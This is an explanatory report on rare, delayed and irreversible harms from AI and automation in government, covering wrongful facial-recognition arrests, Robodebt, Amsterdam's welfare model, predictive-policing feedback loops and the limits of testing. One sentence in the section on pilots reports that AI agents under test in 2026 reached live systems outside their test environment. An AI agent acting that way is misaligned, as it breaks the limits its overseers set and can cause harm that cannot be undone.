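# Long-tail and hard-to-reverse harms from AI in government and defence

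## What makes a harm from government AI long-tail or hard to reverse?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses data to predict, classify, rank or recommend. Governments and armed forces use it in work ranging from paying welfare benefits to choosing military targets. Most errors are small and officials can correct them, for example by fixing an address or repaying a fee. But some errors kill or imprison people, go unnoticed for years, or cause damage that no later decision can repair. Writers on AI policy call these long-tail and hard-to-reverse harms.

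Long-tail and hard-to-reverse harms arise mainly in *high-stakes deployments*, uses of an AI system where its output can affect life, liberty, livelihood, basic rights or national security. The stakes depend on the use, so the same face-matching program is low-stakes when it sorts a museum's photographs and high-stakes when a detective relies on it to seek an arrest warrant. The software does not have to be advanced. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) reviewed more than 200 recorded incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and concluded that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to the model's capability. Many of her cases involve simple, single-purpose tools. In defence, some systems exist to do harm, and armed forces may lawfully use them against combatants, so an irreversible outcome is not in itself a sign of failure.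 The concern there is harm that falls on the wrong people, or on more people than the law allows.

Under full automation, the software's output takes effect without anyone deciding the case. A *decision-support system* ranks, flags or recommends, and a person formally decides. Arkansas came close to full automation when it used an algorithm to turn answers to a health questionnaire into hours of home care for disabled people. The algorithm applied fixed rules and involved no machine learning. Police and immigration systems often only support decisions, at least on paper, but the person deciding may add very little. ETS, the organisation that ran an English test for immigrants to Britain, used voice-recognition software to catch people who sat the test for someone else. As Hoffmann recounts, the software flagged 97% of recordings over three years. Two members of staff had to agree before a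 result became invalid, yet they invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled thousands of visas. The reviewers should have realised from the 97% flag rate that the software could not tell cheats from honest candidates. Hoffmann thinks the likely cause was *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, though it is unclear whether the reviewers had any training in comparing voices.

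When an automated decision is wrong, an agency can, at least in principle, correct the program and run the cases again. Errors from decision support are harder to undo because a person made the final decision. A warrant or a visa cancellation stays in force even after the software is switched off, and a court or an official has to revoke it, usually one case at a time.

### Two meanings of "long tail"

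Statisticians use "long tail" for the far end of a probability distribution, where events are rare and extreme. Insurers use it for claims that arrive many years after the event that caused them, as asbestos claims did. A *long-tail harm* from government AI is one that is rare but severe, or that appears or continues long after the decision that caused it.

An air-defence program might label a million radar tracks correctly and then label one airliner as a missile. If the crew fires, the harm is rare, severe and publicly known within hours. Other harms appear late and need not be rare. If an education ministry's program sorts seven-year-olds into school streams and underrates children who stammer, no single decision looks disastrous, and the pattern shows only when the children reach the labour market as adults.

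Two delays help describe such cases. The *detection lag* is the time between the first harm and its recognition by someone able to stop it, and the *remedy lag* is the time from that recognition to redress for the people harmed. The detection lag is close to zero for the airliner but may be fifteen years for the school streams. A *feedback loop* can lengthen it in the schools, because the system's output shapes the data people later use to judge the system. Children in the lower stream get easier lessons and score worse, and their scores then seem to confirm that the program placed them correctly.

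AI incident records capture both kinds of harm poorly. Hoffmann takes her cases from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection that depends on press reports, and she points out that harms without a discrete event rarely enter it. Khan and Prithula's *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) lists late appearance ("manifestation latency") among the properties that make harms worse or harder to trace. With rare harms, the problem is working out how often they occur. The database holds at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest after faulty facial recognition, and the ACLU of Georgia, a civil-liberties organisation, counts more than a dozen such arrests in the United States. Nobody can turn either count into a rate without knowing how many searches police ran.

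### Four stages of undoing

An official who claims to have put a wrong right may mean any of four things:

1. stopping the system, so that it produces no new cases;
2. correcting the decision, for example by revoking a warrant or cancelling a debt;
3. restoring the person or the situation to the earlier position;
4. paying compensation.

A *hard-to-reverse harm* is one that people can undo only in part, with great difficulty, or only soon after it happens. An *irreversible harm* is one where no later action can restore what the victim lost, though the state may still pay compensation. The everyday word "remedy" obscures this distinction. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012) uses it for apologies, restitution, rehabilitation, compensation, punishment and guarantees against repetition, so a government can truthfully announce a remedy after providing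 only one of these.

The case of Angela Lipps, a woman from Tennessee, shows how far apart the stages can be. In April and May 2025 someone used stolen identities to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Gulf News reports in *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* that an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on a fake identity card through facial-recognition software, which returned Lipps's social-media picture as a possible lead. Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that someone had checked the surveillance photographs in the same way. Officers arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025. She spent more than three months in custody in Tennessee, partly over unrelated probation violations, before her transfer to North Dakota. Her lawyer then produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. The detective,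 the prosecutors and a judge agreed to drop the charges, and she left jail around Christmas Eve.

The software's role in this is disputed. FindLaw, a legal information site, reports that Dave Zibolski, then the police chief, said the match was not the only evidence behind the warrant. The city also denies that its detective presented the match as a positive identification, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*.

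Fargo completed the first two stages, with gaps. Its police stopped using matches from West Fargo, but West Fargo kept its Clearview AI software and said it would continue lending it to other agencies, according to Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors*. The charges were dismissed "without prejudice", so prosecutors can bring them again. Zibolski said the police were still not certain that Lipps had no part in the scheme. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reported her lawyer's complaint in September 2026 that nobody had formally cleared her name.

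Lipps has not been restored to her former position, and for the most part she could not have been. Besides spending months in jail, she says she lost her home, her car and other belongings, and her lawsuit describes panic attacks and a fear of strangers that have continued after treatment. No court has yet ruled on those claims. If they are right, money can replace the car and perhaps the home, but no court order can return the months in jail. Khan and Prithula write that a mistaken arrest "may be resolved quickly". Some mistaken arrests are, but this one took over five months, and the suspicion has continued since.

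Lipps has not been compensated. She is suing for $10 million, and in early December 2026 *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit*, from the local radio station Electric 94.9, reported that the city wants a federal judge to dismiss the suit with prejudice, which would bar her from bringing the same claims again. The prosecutors' dismissal of the charges against her did not bar them from charging her again. Measured from her arrest, the detection lag was a little over five months, and the remedy lag had passed eleven months by the time of the report.

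### Severity

Human-rights bodies compare harms like these by their *severity*, which combines how serious a harm is (scale), how many people it affects (scope) and how far it can be undone (reversibility). The concept comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. According to the official commentary to Principle 14, which Shift's *Pillar 2* reproduces, "Severity of impacts will be judged by their scale, scope and irremediable character." The UN's 2012 guide explains "irremediable character" as any limit on the ability to return people to a position equal or equivalent to the one they had before. Money counts only to the extent that it does this. On this test, awarding Lipps $10 million would still leave the harm partly irremediable.

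The Guiding Principles set a global standard of conduct for companies, while states have separate duties under human-rights treaties. The three-part test has since come into use in public administration. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a voluntary guide to assessing AI risks, applies it to systems run by public or private bodies. The European Union's AI Act makes reversibility one of the grounds for adding a use to its high-risk list.

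Ranking harms by severity can put a rare harm above a common one with a higher expected cost. Suppose a benefits program underpays 100,000 people by $10 each, a total loss of $1 million, and a second program has a 1% chance of causing a death. At $10 million per life, the second program's expected loss is only $100,000, a tenth of the first's. The United Nations holds that severity is the predominant factor in human-rights risk and that probability mainly helps decide which risks to address first. By that standard, the death outranks the underpayment, which the agency can repay.

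The Council of Europe treats a harm's duration as part of its scope. Khan and Prithula treat duration and reversibility as distinct attributes, which seems the better choice. A tax office that overcharges people for ten years and then repays them with interest has done lasting but largely reversible harm, whereas a mistaken air strike can do irreversible harm in seconds. Khan and Prithula's ranking of eleven categories of harm by irreversibility is less convincing, because it rests on their own judgement and places damage to infrastructure above bodily harm, which includes death.

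Reversibility also depends on who suffers the harm and how soon help comes. The Council of Europe notes that some groups need more effort than others to recover, and that delay can make a harm less reversible. Lipps could not post her $100,000 bail, and she says she lost her home during the months she was detained. A detainee with savings might have paid the bail, gone home and kept up the rent.

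Severity measures how much damage an act does, but not whether the act was permissible. Khan and Prithula point out that, for someone who judges acts by duties or rights, jailing an innocent person is wrong whether or not the person is later released and the harm repaired.

### Six kinds of irreversibility

Harms from government AI are hard to reverse for different reasons, so a safeguard against one harm may not help with another. The time spans in the table are rough judgements.

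| Kind | What nobody can restore | How long the chance to correct lasts | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost life, health or years | The dead, a permanently damaged body or mind, time in detention or without care | Until the act, for a death; for detention or withheld care it shrinks day by day | Operators and commanders before the act; courts, doctors and agencies while the loss is growing |
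| Information that has spread | Secrecy, or a reputation from before the accusation | Until the first copy leaves the holder's control, often hours or days | The original holder, then every recipient, some of them abroad |
| Loss of an institution's ability to manage without the system | Experienced staff, working alternatives, knowledge of how to decide cases by hand | Usually some years, until the old staff and procedures have gone | Agency heads, those who set the budget, the supplier |
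| Escalation between states | The restraint that held before the first exchange, and the lives it protected | Minutes to days | Leaders of at least two states, neither of whom controls the other |
| Entrenched political power | Fair competition for office and the freedom to organise against the government | Until those in power control the bodies that could remove them | Courts, legislators, election officials, security forces, voters |
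| Precedent | The earlier presumption against the use | Until others copy the first use; reversal gets harder with each copy | Courts, legislatures, parties to a treaty |

Only the first row always meets the strict definition of irreversible harm. Leaked information comes close, because an agency can delete its own copy and ask others to delete theirs but can hardly prove that no copy survives. A ministry whose staff no longer know how to work without a system can hire and train people again. The danger there is *lock-in*, where leaving the system is so difficult or expensive that it stays in use even when a better choice exists. Wars and entrenched rule also end, but rarely when the victims would have chosen or without greater losses than they would have accepted.

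The third column matters most when compared with the detection lag. If recognising an error takes longer than the time available to correct it, a reversible harm becomes irreversible in practice. A commander with ten minutes to respond to a false warning cannot use a review that takes a week. An agency whose last experienced caseworker retires in five years has time to find out what it is losing, provided that somebody looks.

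Precedent is the least obvious of these factors because it does no visible damage. Officials who want to use a practice for the first time must justify it, but once it has been used, those who would refuse it must explain why the new case differs from the accepted one. Proponents tend to start with a target whom few people will defend, such as a terrorist or a fraud ring, and by the time another agency asks to use the practice, suppliers have a product to sell and staff are trained. *Function creep*, the use of data or a system for purposes beyond the one for which it was introduced, is similar but stays with one system or set of data, whereas a precedent can spread between agencies or countries that share no software. Refusing the first use therefore has what economists call option value, because it preserves a choice for later.

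American policing offers suggestive evidence that early uses of a technology can make later ones acceptable. The ACLU of Georgia recalls that when the ACLU sued the Detroit police in 2021 over the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, supporters of facial recognition called the case an isolated mistake. It lists later arrests in Reno, Phoenix, New York and, in August 2025, Orlando. The sequence does not prove that early uses made later ones acceptable, because each police force may have adopted the tools simply because they were useful. Fargo's response can also be read two ways. Zibolski issued a temporary directive that limits facial recognition to the criminal investigation division, sends cases through recognised state or federal centres, and requires training and monthly reports. The directive is a correction, but it also gives the practice an official procedure in a department whose lawyers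 concede that it had no formal written policy on the technology. A ruling on Lipps's suit could add a legal precedent. Biometric Update expects the outcome to help settle who is responsible when police act on another agency's match, although a single trial court's decision would not bind other courts.

Precedents are sometimes reversed. Armies used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War, and in 1925 states agreed to prohibit its use in war. They took until the 1990s to agree on a treaty that banned the weapons themselves and provided for inspections.

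### Why the state is a special case

Much of the harm in the table's first row is possible only because a government may lawfully use force. A state can send armed officers to seize a person and hold her in a jail far from home, as it did with Lipps, and in war it can kill. Companies also do lasting damage with software, and a bank's mistaken fraud flag can affect a customer for years, but a bank can only refuse its services.

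People also cannot switch to another provider. A disabled person in Arkansas who disliked the care algorithm could not join a different Medicaid programme, and an immigrant to Britain has only one government to ask for a visa. When a company's product fails badly enough, the company loses customers, which is a crude warning that a public agency never receives.

One agency's rules often cover everyone in the same situation, so a single flaw can repeat across a whole population. The Arkansas software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and Hoffmann reports that it produced wrong results for more than 19% of the programme's beneficiaries. Despite complaints over some time, neither the agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code.

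It is harder to complain against a state. Intelligence services and armed forces may keep a system's existence secret, and people who do not know that software flagged them cannot contest the result. Even when the facts are public, the law may protect the officials. Fargo and its detective claim qualified immunity, among other defences. This American doctrine shields officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. They also stress that other agencies ran the searches. If the court divides responsibility this way, a person in Lipps's position may struggle to find anyone liable for the whole chain of errors.

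However, states have ways to repair harm that few companies can match. Courts can order an agency to open its software to inspection, as the Arkansas litigation shows. A legislature can annul thousands of wrong decisions with one statute, and a treasury can pay pensions to victims for decades, long after a private firm might have gone bankrupt. Voters can remove a government that refuses to do either. A state may therefore be better able than a company to make amends for harm from its AI, at least when money or a new decision can remedy the loss.

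The strength of this argument depends on who the victims are. Hoffmann observes that courts help only those with the resources to use them, and she recommends that agencies run their own complaint procedures, with human review, so that people can get redress without a lawsuit. Elections work best against harms that many voters notice. A few wrongful arrests scattered across a large country seldom decide an election, and people whom a state attacks abroad cannot vote in its elections.

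## Why do tests and pilots miss the worst harms?

An agency that buys or builds an AI system usually tests it on past cases and may then run a pilot, a trial on a limited number of live cases. Tests and pilots find common faults well, but they will probably miss a fault that ruins one person in 50,000, and a three-month pilot cannot reveal damage that takes ten years to appear.

### What a clean record allows

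Suppose a system has handled *n* cases without a serious error. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the largest *p* that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in their patients. It works for samples of more than 30.

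After 3,000 clean trials, the error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If an agency then made a million decisions, it could make 1,000 serious errors, which would be consistent with its test results. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. To lower that upper limit to one in a million, the agency would need three million clean trials, which for most agencies would mean running the system at full scale.

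A clean record is also weak evidence of safety if nobody looked hard for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, recommends asking how thorough the search was, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Short studies miss harms that appear late. A three-month pilot of a program that sorts children into school streams cannot show its effect on their adult earnings, however many children take part. Researchers can measure slow outcomes, but it takes years. Georgia State University's randomised trial of data-driven student advising took six years and found that the advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

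### Averages and shared flaws

A program can have high average accuracy and still do very badly on the cases that matter. If one radar track in a million is a hostile missile, a program that labels every track harmless is 99.9999% accurate but never detects a missile. Liu and colleagues cite a real example from American hospitals, the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Outside researchers found that it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. A single accuracy figure would have hidden the misses, because most patients do not have sepsis.

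Averages also don't show whether errors happen singly or together. In a benefits office with 1,000 claimants, each person might have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly losing a payment. On average, one person would lose a payment, and the chance of six or more people losing one would be about 6 in 10,000. If the errors instead came from a shared software flaw with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring, the average would still be one person, but all 1,000 would lose their payments if the flaw occurred.

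The shared error would be harder to reverse than the independent ones. An appeals office that can handle five cases a month would easily keep up with the independent errors, but it would need more than sixteen years to work through the cases caused by the shared one. By then, many claimants would have lost things that back payment cannot restore.

Shared flaws also undermine the 3/*n* rule, which requires independent trials. If a flaw appears only after a change in the law, 3,000 test cases from before the change provide no evidence about it. The Arkansas care algorithm and Australia's Robodebt scheme both had shared flaws. Robodebt, which used simple automation rather than machine learning, applied the same faulty income averaging to welfare recipients across the country.

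A flaw in one general-purpose AI model could affect several agencies that use it. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) lists correlated failures across several high-stakes fields as a possible catastrophic risk of such models, not as something that has already happened. A benefits agency, a border force and a police department might each test its own product and find it sound, without knowing that all three products depend on the same model and fail on the same unusual input.

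### Outcomes that nobody records

Test data also have a gap when an agency's own decisions determine which outcomes it observes. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome used to check a prediction. D'Amour encountered it as a student while advising a company that made very small loans (*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, 2025). When a loan officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused, the company could tell from the repayment record which of them was right. But when the officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

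Similar gaps occur in much of government. A court learns whether the defendants it released came back for trial, but not whether those it detained would have. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that child protection agencies see some outcomes, such as a placement in foster care, only for the cases they chose to investigate. Medical researchers have studied a similar problem, called verification bias, since at least 1983. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart-disease prediction, cites evidence that testing a model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially bias estimates of how it will perform on everyone.

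Who suffers from the invisible mistakes depends on the decision. D'Amour observes that in lending, the visible mistakes are bad loans, which cost the lender money, while the invisible ones are refusals of people who would have repaid. Bail works the same way, except that the invisible mistake may put someone in jail for months. In child protection, it may leave a child in danger.

A welfare agency might receive 10,000 claims, investigate 700 and find serious errors in 350. It would know that half its investigations were justified, but not how many of the other 9,300 claims were wrong, or how many honest people withdrew a claim because an investigator's letter frightened them. A new model might match all 700 known results and still do badly on the rest. The best remedy available is to investigate a random sample of the 9,300, but that means intruding on people whom nobody suspects, and by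 the 3/*n* rule the sample would have to be very large to detect a rare error. Courts have even less room to experiment, since few judges would release defendants at random to study the outcomes.

### Predictive policing

Missing outcomes do more damage when a system uses recorded outcomes to make its next predictions. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this feedback loop in software that uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. It uses an urn model in which red balls stand for crimes recorded in district A and black balls for crimes recorded in district B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the city's only patrol to the matching district. The patrol finds a crime there with probability λ, the district's true crime rate. If it finds one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.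 In the simplest version, only patrols create records.

Let the two districts have the same true crime rate, and start the urn with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, perhaps because police used to patrol A more heavily. The next recorded crime will come from A with probability 0.6. The expected share of red balls after that record is:

0.6 × (61/101) + 0.4 × (60/101) = 60.6/101 = 0.6

So on average the share does not change, and the same calculation applies at every later step. Police find more crime in A because they go there more often, and the new records seem to confirm the old ones.

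An individual city's share may drift up or down by luck. In the long run it settles at a random value from a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape here depends only on the starting counts. If the urn starts with 60 and 40 balls, the share averages 60% and usually ends up between 50% and 70%. If it starts with six and four, the average is the same, but the share could easily end up at 30% or 85%. If the police instead chose a district by tossing a fair coin each day, the records would converge on the correct answer of 50%.

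Ensign and colleagues also proved that when true crime rates differ slightly, say 10% in one district and 11% in the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. This can take a very long time. If each district starts with 50 records, it would typically take on the order of 100,000 records before the patrols split even two to one. The shift is faster when old records expire. In one simulation, based on drug-crime data from Oakland, California, each record had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. The district with more crime should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days its share was heading towards 100%. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

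The proposed correction is to discard some of the crimes that patrols discover. If police go to one district 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, the agency drops 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and 10% in the second. In the 60/40 example, A gains 0.6 × λ × 0.4 = 0.24λ records a day on average, and B gains 0.4 × λ × 0.6 = 0.24λ. Because these rates are equal, the initial imbalance gradually fades. The agency can filter the data without altering the software, which helps when a vendor keeps the code secret. Reports from residents need separate treatment, since they do not depend on where the patrol went.

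The correction depends on the assumption, which Ensign and colleagues call crucial, that police discoveries and residents' reports both follow the true crime rate. They acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and type of offence. If officers record minor offences in district A that they would ignore in district B, the correction will preserve that bias. The model also has only two districts and leaves out other information that real software may use.

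There is little evidence from actual policing. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a randomised field trial in Pittsburgh whose designers left out arrests and drug offences because policing practices bias those records. They instead used selected crime reports and emergency calls, but warned that calls can also be biased. Because they excluded much of the data that drive the feedback loop, the trial could not show how strong the loop would have been with those data included. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation by the news outlet The Markup, which found that the software's predictions in American cities were often orders of magnitude higher in neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. A feedback loop could produce that pattern, but so could differences in crime reporting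 or crime rates.

A simulation of Baltimore suggests that a short pilot might mislead a police force. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average than conventional hot-spot policing, which concentrates patrols where past crime was highest. Both methods produced feedback loops, but in most scenarios predictive policing amplified bias faster. A city that compared the two for a few months could have chosen the predictive system and only later noticed that its bias was growing faster.

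### Change after launch

A test on past cases is informative only while new cases resemble them. Many agencies buy software that the vendor developed for a different population, and Liu and colleagues warn that these agencies often cannot rely on the vendor's performance figures. A test can also become irrelevant when an agency puts the same software to a new use. If a council tests a program for deciding which families to offer extra help and later uses it to decide whose children to remove, the old error rate is a poor guide to how often the program will be wrong about removals.

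Adversaries make the problem worse. Once a fraud ring learns which answers trigger an investigation, it stops giving them, so a growing share of the people flagged are honest people who give the same answers. Adversaries can also make rare failures common. If an input that confuses a targeting system appears once in a million ordinary cases, an enemy who discovers it may be able to confuse the system every time. The 3/*n* rule does not apply here, because the enemy does not choose cases at random.

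The staff who check the software's output may also change. UK Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) describes a hiring manager who approves an AI tool's scores because they look plausible. One manager doing this may cause little harm, but if the habit spreads through an organisation, any bias in the tool will affect recruitment across the organisation. Staff in a pilot often have more time and closer supervision than those who use the system later, so a pilot may overstate how many errors the later users will catch.

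Amsterdam's Smart Check is an unusually well-documented case of a system that passed its tests and then failed in use. The city began designing the machine-learning model in 2019 to decide which welfare applications investigators should examine. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. The city reweighted the training data, and the gap almost disappeared. Internal tests then showed a 20% improvement in accuracy, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach.

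In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. Investigations went up, although the aim had been to reduce them, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants. The city ended the pilot that November.

Selective labels probably explain part of the failure. The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and investigators had found grounds for concern in more than half of them. In normal work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model catches 80% of problem applications and wrongly flags 30% of sound ones. If half of all applications are problems, nearly three in four flags are correct, but with the same model only one in six is correct if 7% of applications are problems.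 Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of flags by raising the score needed for an investigation. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance because there were so few applications in each group.

The Amsterdam pilot revealed serious faults before the city adopted the system permanently, as a pilot should. But those faults affected a large share of applicants. If the model had also had a fault that affected one applicant in 5,000, a pilot of 1,600 would have missed it nearly three times in four.

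Liu and colleagues mention that mortality was lower after a different sepsis warning system was introduced, so good test results are sometimes reliable. Starting small limits how many people a bad system can harm, but a trial's mistakes can't always be reversed. In 2026, for example, AI agents under test reached live systems outside the test environment.

### A fair comparison with people

Discussing the Amsterdam case, AI-ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human decision-makers. The objection is reasonable, since nobody tests a new judge on 3,000 cases and human errors also go unrecorded. Amsterdam's analysis found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city went back to those caseworkers when it dropped Smart Check. It has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed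 it several times.

The software should therefore be judged against what would happen without it. Liu and colleagues call this the "bureaucratic counterfactual", and for bail it means judges using their own discretion. Simple before-and-after figures are a poor measure of the difference. Pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced risk scores in 2017, but Liu and colleagues caution that the effect of such scores is hard to separate from that of wider criminal-justice reforms.

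A randomised trial can give better evidence of how AI affects decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between demanding cash bail and releasing people on a promise to return. The judge saw a risk score and a recommendation in about half of 1,891 hearings, chosen at random. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases without them and about 25% with them. So the recommendation had some influence, but the judge's error rate did not improve.

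Random assignment also gets around part of the selective labels problem. It lets researchers measure the difference between the error rates of a judge with the score and a judge without it, even though they can't know either rate on its own. For the software acting alone, they can only calculate a range, because in the hearings without a score the judge demanded cash bail from 89 people whom the software would have released without it, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The range was still narrow enough to show that the software alone did worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. It tended to recommend cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble. Other courts may differ, but *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

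Even the Dane County trial compared ordinary error rates, and its fewer than 2,000 hearings were too few to show which arrangement leads to fewer one-in-100,000 disasters. Since such cases will rarely occur during a trial, an agency could write realistic examples and give the same ones to caseworkers, to the software, and to caseworkers using the software. It should also compare how often each group makes the same mistake in many cases at once. Every copy of a program has the same flaws, whereas a hundred caseworkers with different habits will seldom all make the same mistake on the same day, though common training or prejudice can push them in the same direction.

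A test that compares an AI system with human staff should also give both the same budget. Amsterdam estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on the consultants Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, recalled discussing with a colleague other ways the city could have spent the money, such as on more staff to contact residents in person. Comparing Smart Check with the existing, overstretched welfare office would not show what those extra staff could have achieved.

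## Why do wrong decisions about people outlast the system that made them?

Switching off a faulty program prevents new errors but leaves the old ones in force. A mistaken welfare debt stands until an official cancels it. By then a collection firm may be trying to collect it, and the family that supposedly owes it may have lost its home. Public bodies in Australia, the Netherlands, the United States and Britain each harmed thousands of people in this way, though only the Dutch case involved machine learning.

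### Where correcting the record stops being enough

A wrong decision typically does its damage in five steps:

1. A program or an official flags a person, for example because two databases disagree about her income.
2. The agency turns the flag into a decision, such as a debt, a refusal or a finding of fraud.
3. The agency enforces the decision by cutting her benefit, taking her tax refund or prosecuting her.
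4. Debt collectors, courts, employers or other agencies receive the record and act on it.
5. She loses something that depended on the money or on her good name, such as her home, her health, her job or the care of her children.

Before enforcement starts, an official can usually undo a wrong decision by changing one record. Once it starts, the agency must also return what it took. If the record has reached other organisations, the agency has to find them all and persuade each to reverse its own decision. Some will have no duty to do so. For example, a landlord who evicted a tenant for unpaid rent does not have to take her back if a ministry later discovers that it owed her money.

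### Robodebt's arithmetic

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. The Department of Human Services compared the income recipients had declared with the yearly income their employers had reported to the tax office. For years, its software had flagged about 300,000 such discrepancies annually, but staff had investigated only the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. The new scheme was meant to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with as little staff work as possible. The software matched records and did simple sums. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, points out that it was "not technically an AI system".

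If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated that average as her actual income.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit with no income. She truthfully declares that she earned nothing in those fortnights. Under a simplified version of the rules, she may earn A$150 a fortnight freely and loses 60 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. Her correct debt is zero. Averaging assigns her A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight, which gives:

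(1,000 − 150) × 0.6 = A$510 overpaid per fortnight

510 × 13 = A$6,630

The scheme could also add a 10% penalty automatically, which would bring the bill to A$7,293. The example assumes the employer's return covered the whole year. If the employer had reported her exact dates of work, the software could have assigned her wages to the right half of the year and found no debt, but the dates on these returns were often unreliable.

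Averaging was unlawful because Australian law based the benefit on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which a yearly total cannot show. In November 2019 the government agreed to Federal Court orders declaring a debt calculated this way invalid. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, explained on the policy blog Austaxpolicy that the method was especially unsuitable for students because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

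### Proving a debt false

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, also criticised the scheme for reversing the burden of proof (excerpted by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). Before Robodebt, staff examined the file, spoke to the recipient and could use legal powers to get information from her employer. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the department's figure, sometimes for work she had done five years earlier, when nobody had told her she would need to keep her payslips.

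This rule treated a failure to reply as evidence, so a recipient who had moved house and never saw the letter was treated like one who had no answer to it. A whistleblower also reported in January 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied.

People still on benefit had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department began to withhold part of their payments. The department could order banks and the tax office to hand over former recipients' savings or tax refunds, and software generated the vast majority of those orders. It could also threaten to stop debtors from leaving the country. It passed some debts to three private collection firms, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

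The tax office supplied the figure that produced the debt and later seized refunds to pay that debt. The figure was usually correct for taxing a year's income, so checking it for errors would not have revealed the problem. A tax official, Mr Hirschhorn, told the Royal Commission that his office had taken no specific steps to confirm that every use of its data was lawful under welfare law. The Commission said only that there was a serious question about whether the disclosures were lawful.

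In 2016, Australia's Parliament removed the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, so the government could pursue someone over a wrong debt for the rest of their life. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended restoring the limit, so that welfare recipients would have the same protection as other debtors.

### The warnings

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, responsible for welfare policy, received internal legal advice against averaging. In January and February 2015 it repeatedly raised the need to change the law, according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the Australian legal magazine LSJ. On 20 February Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a document that mentioned that legislation might be needed. But the proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March did not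 explicitly mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

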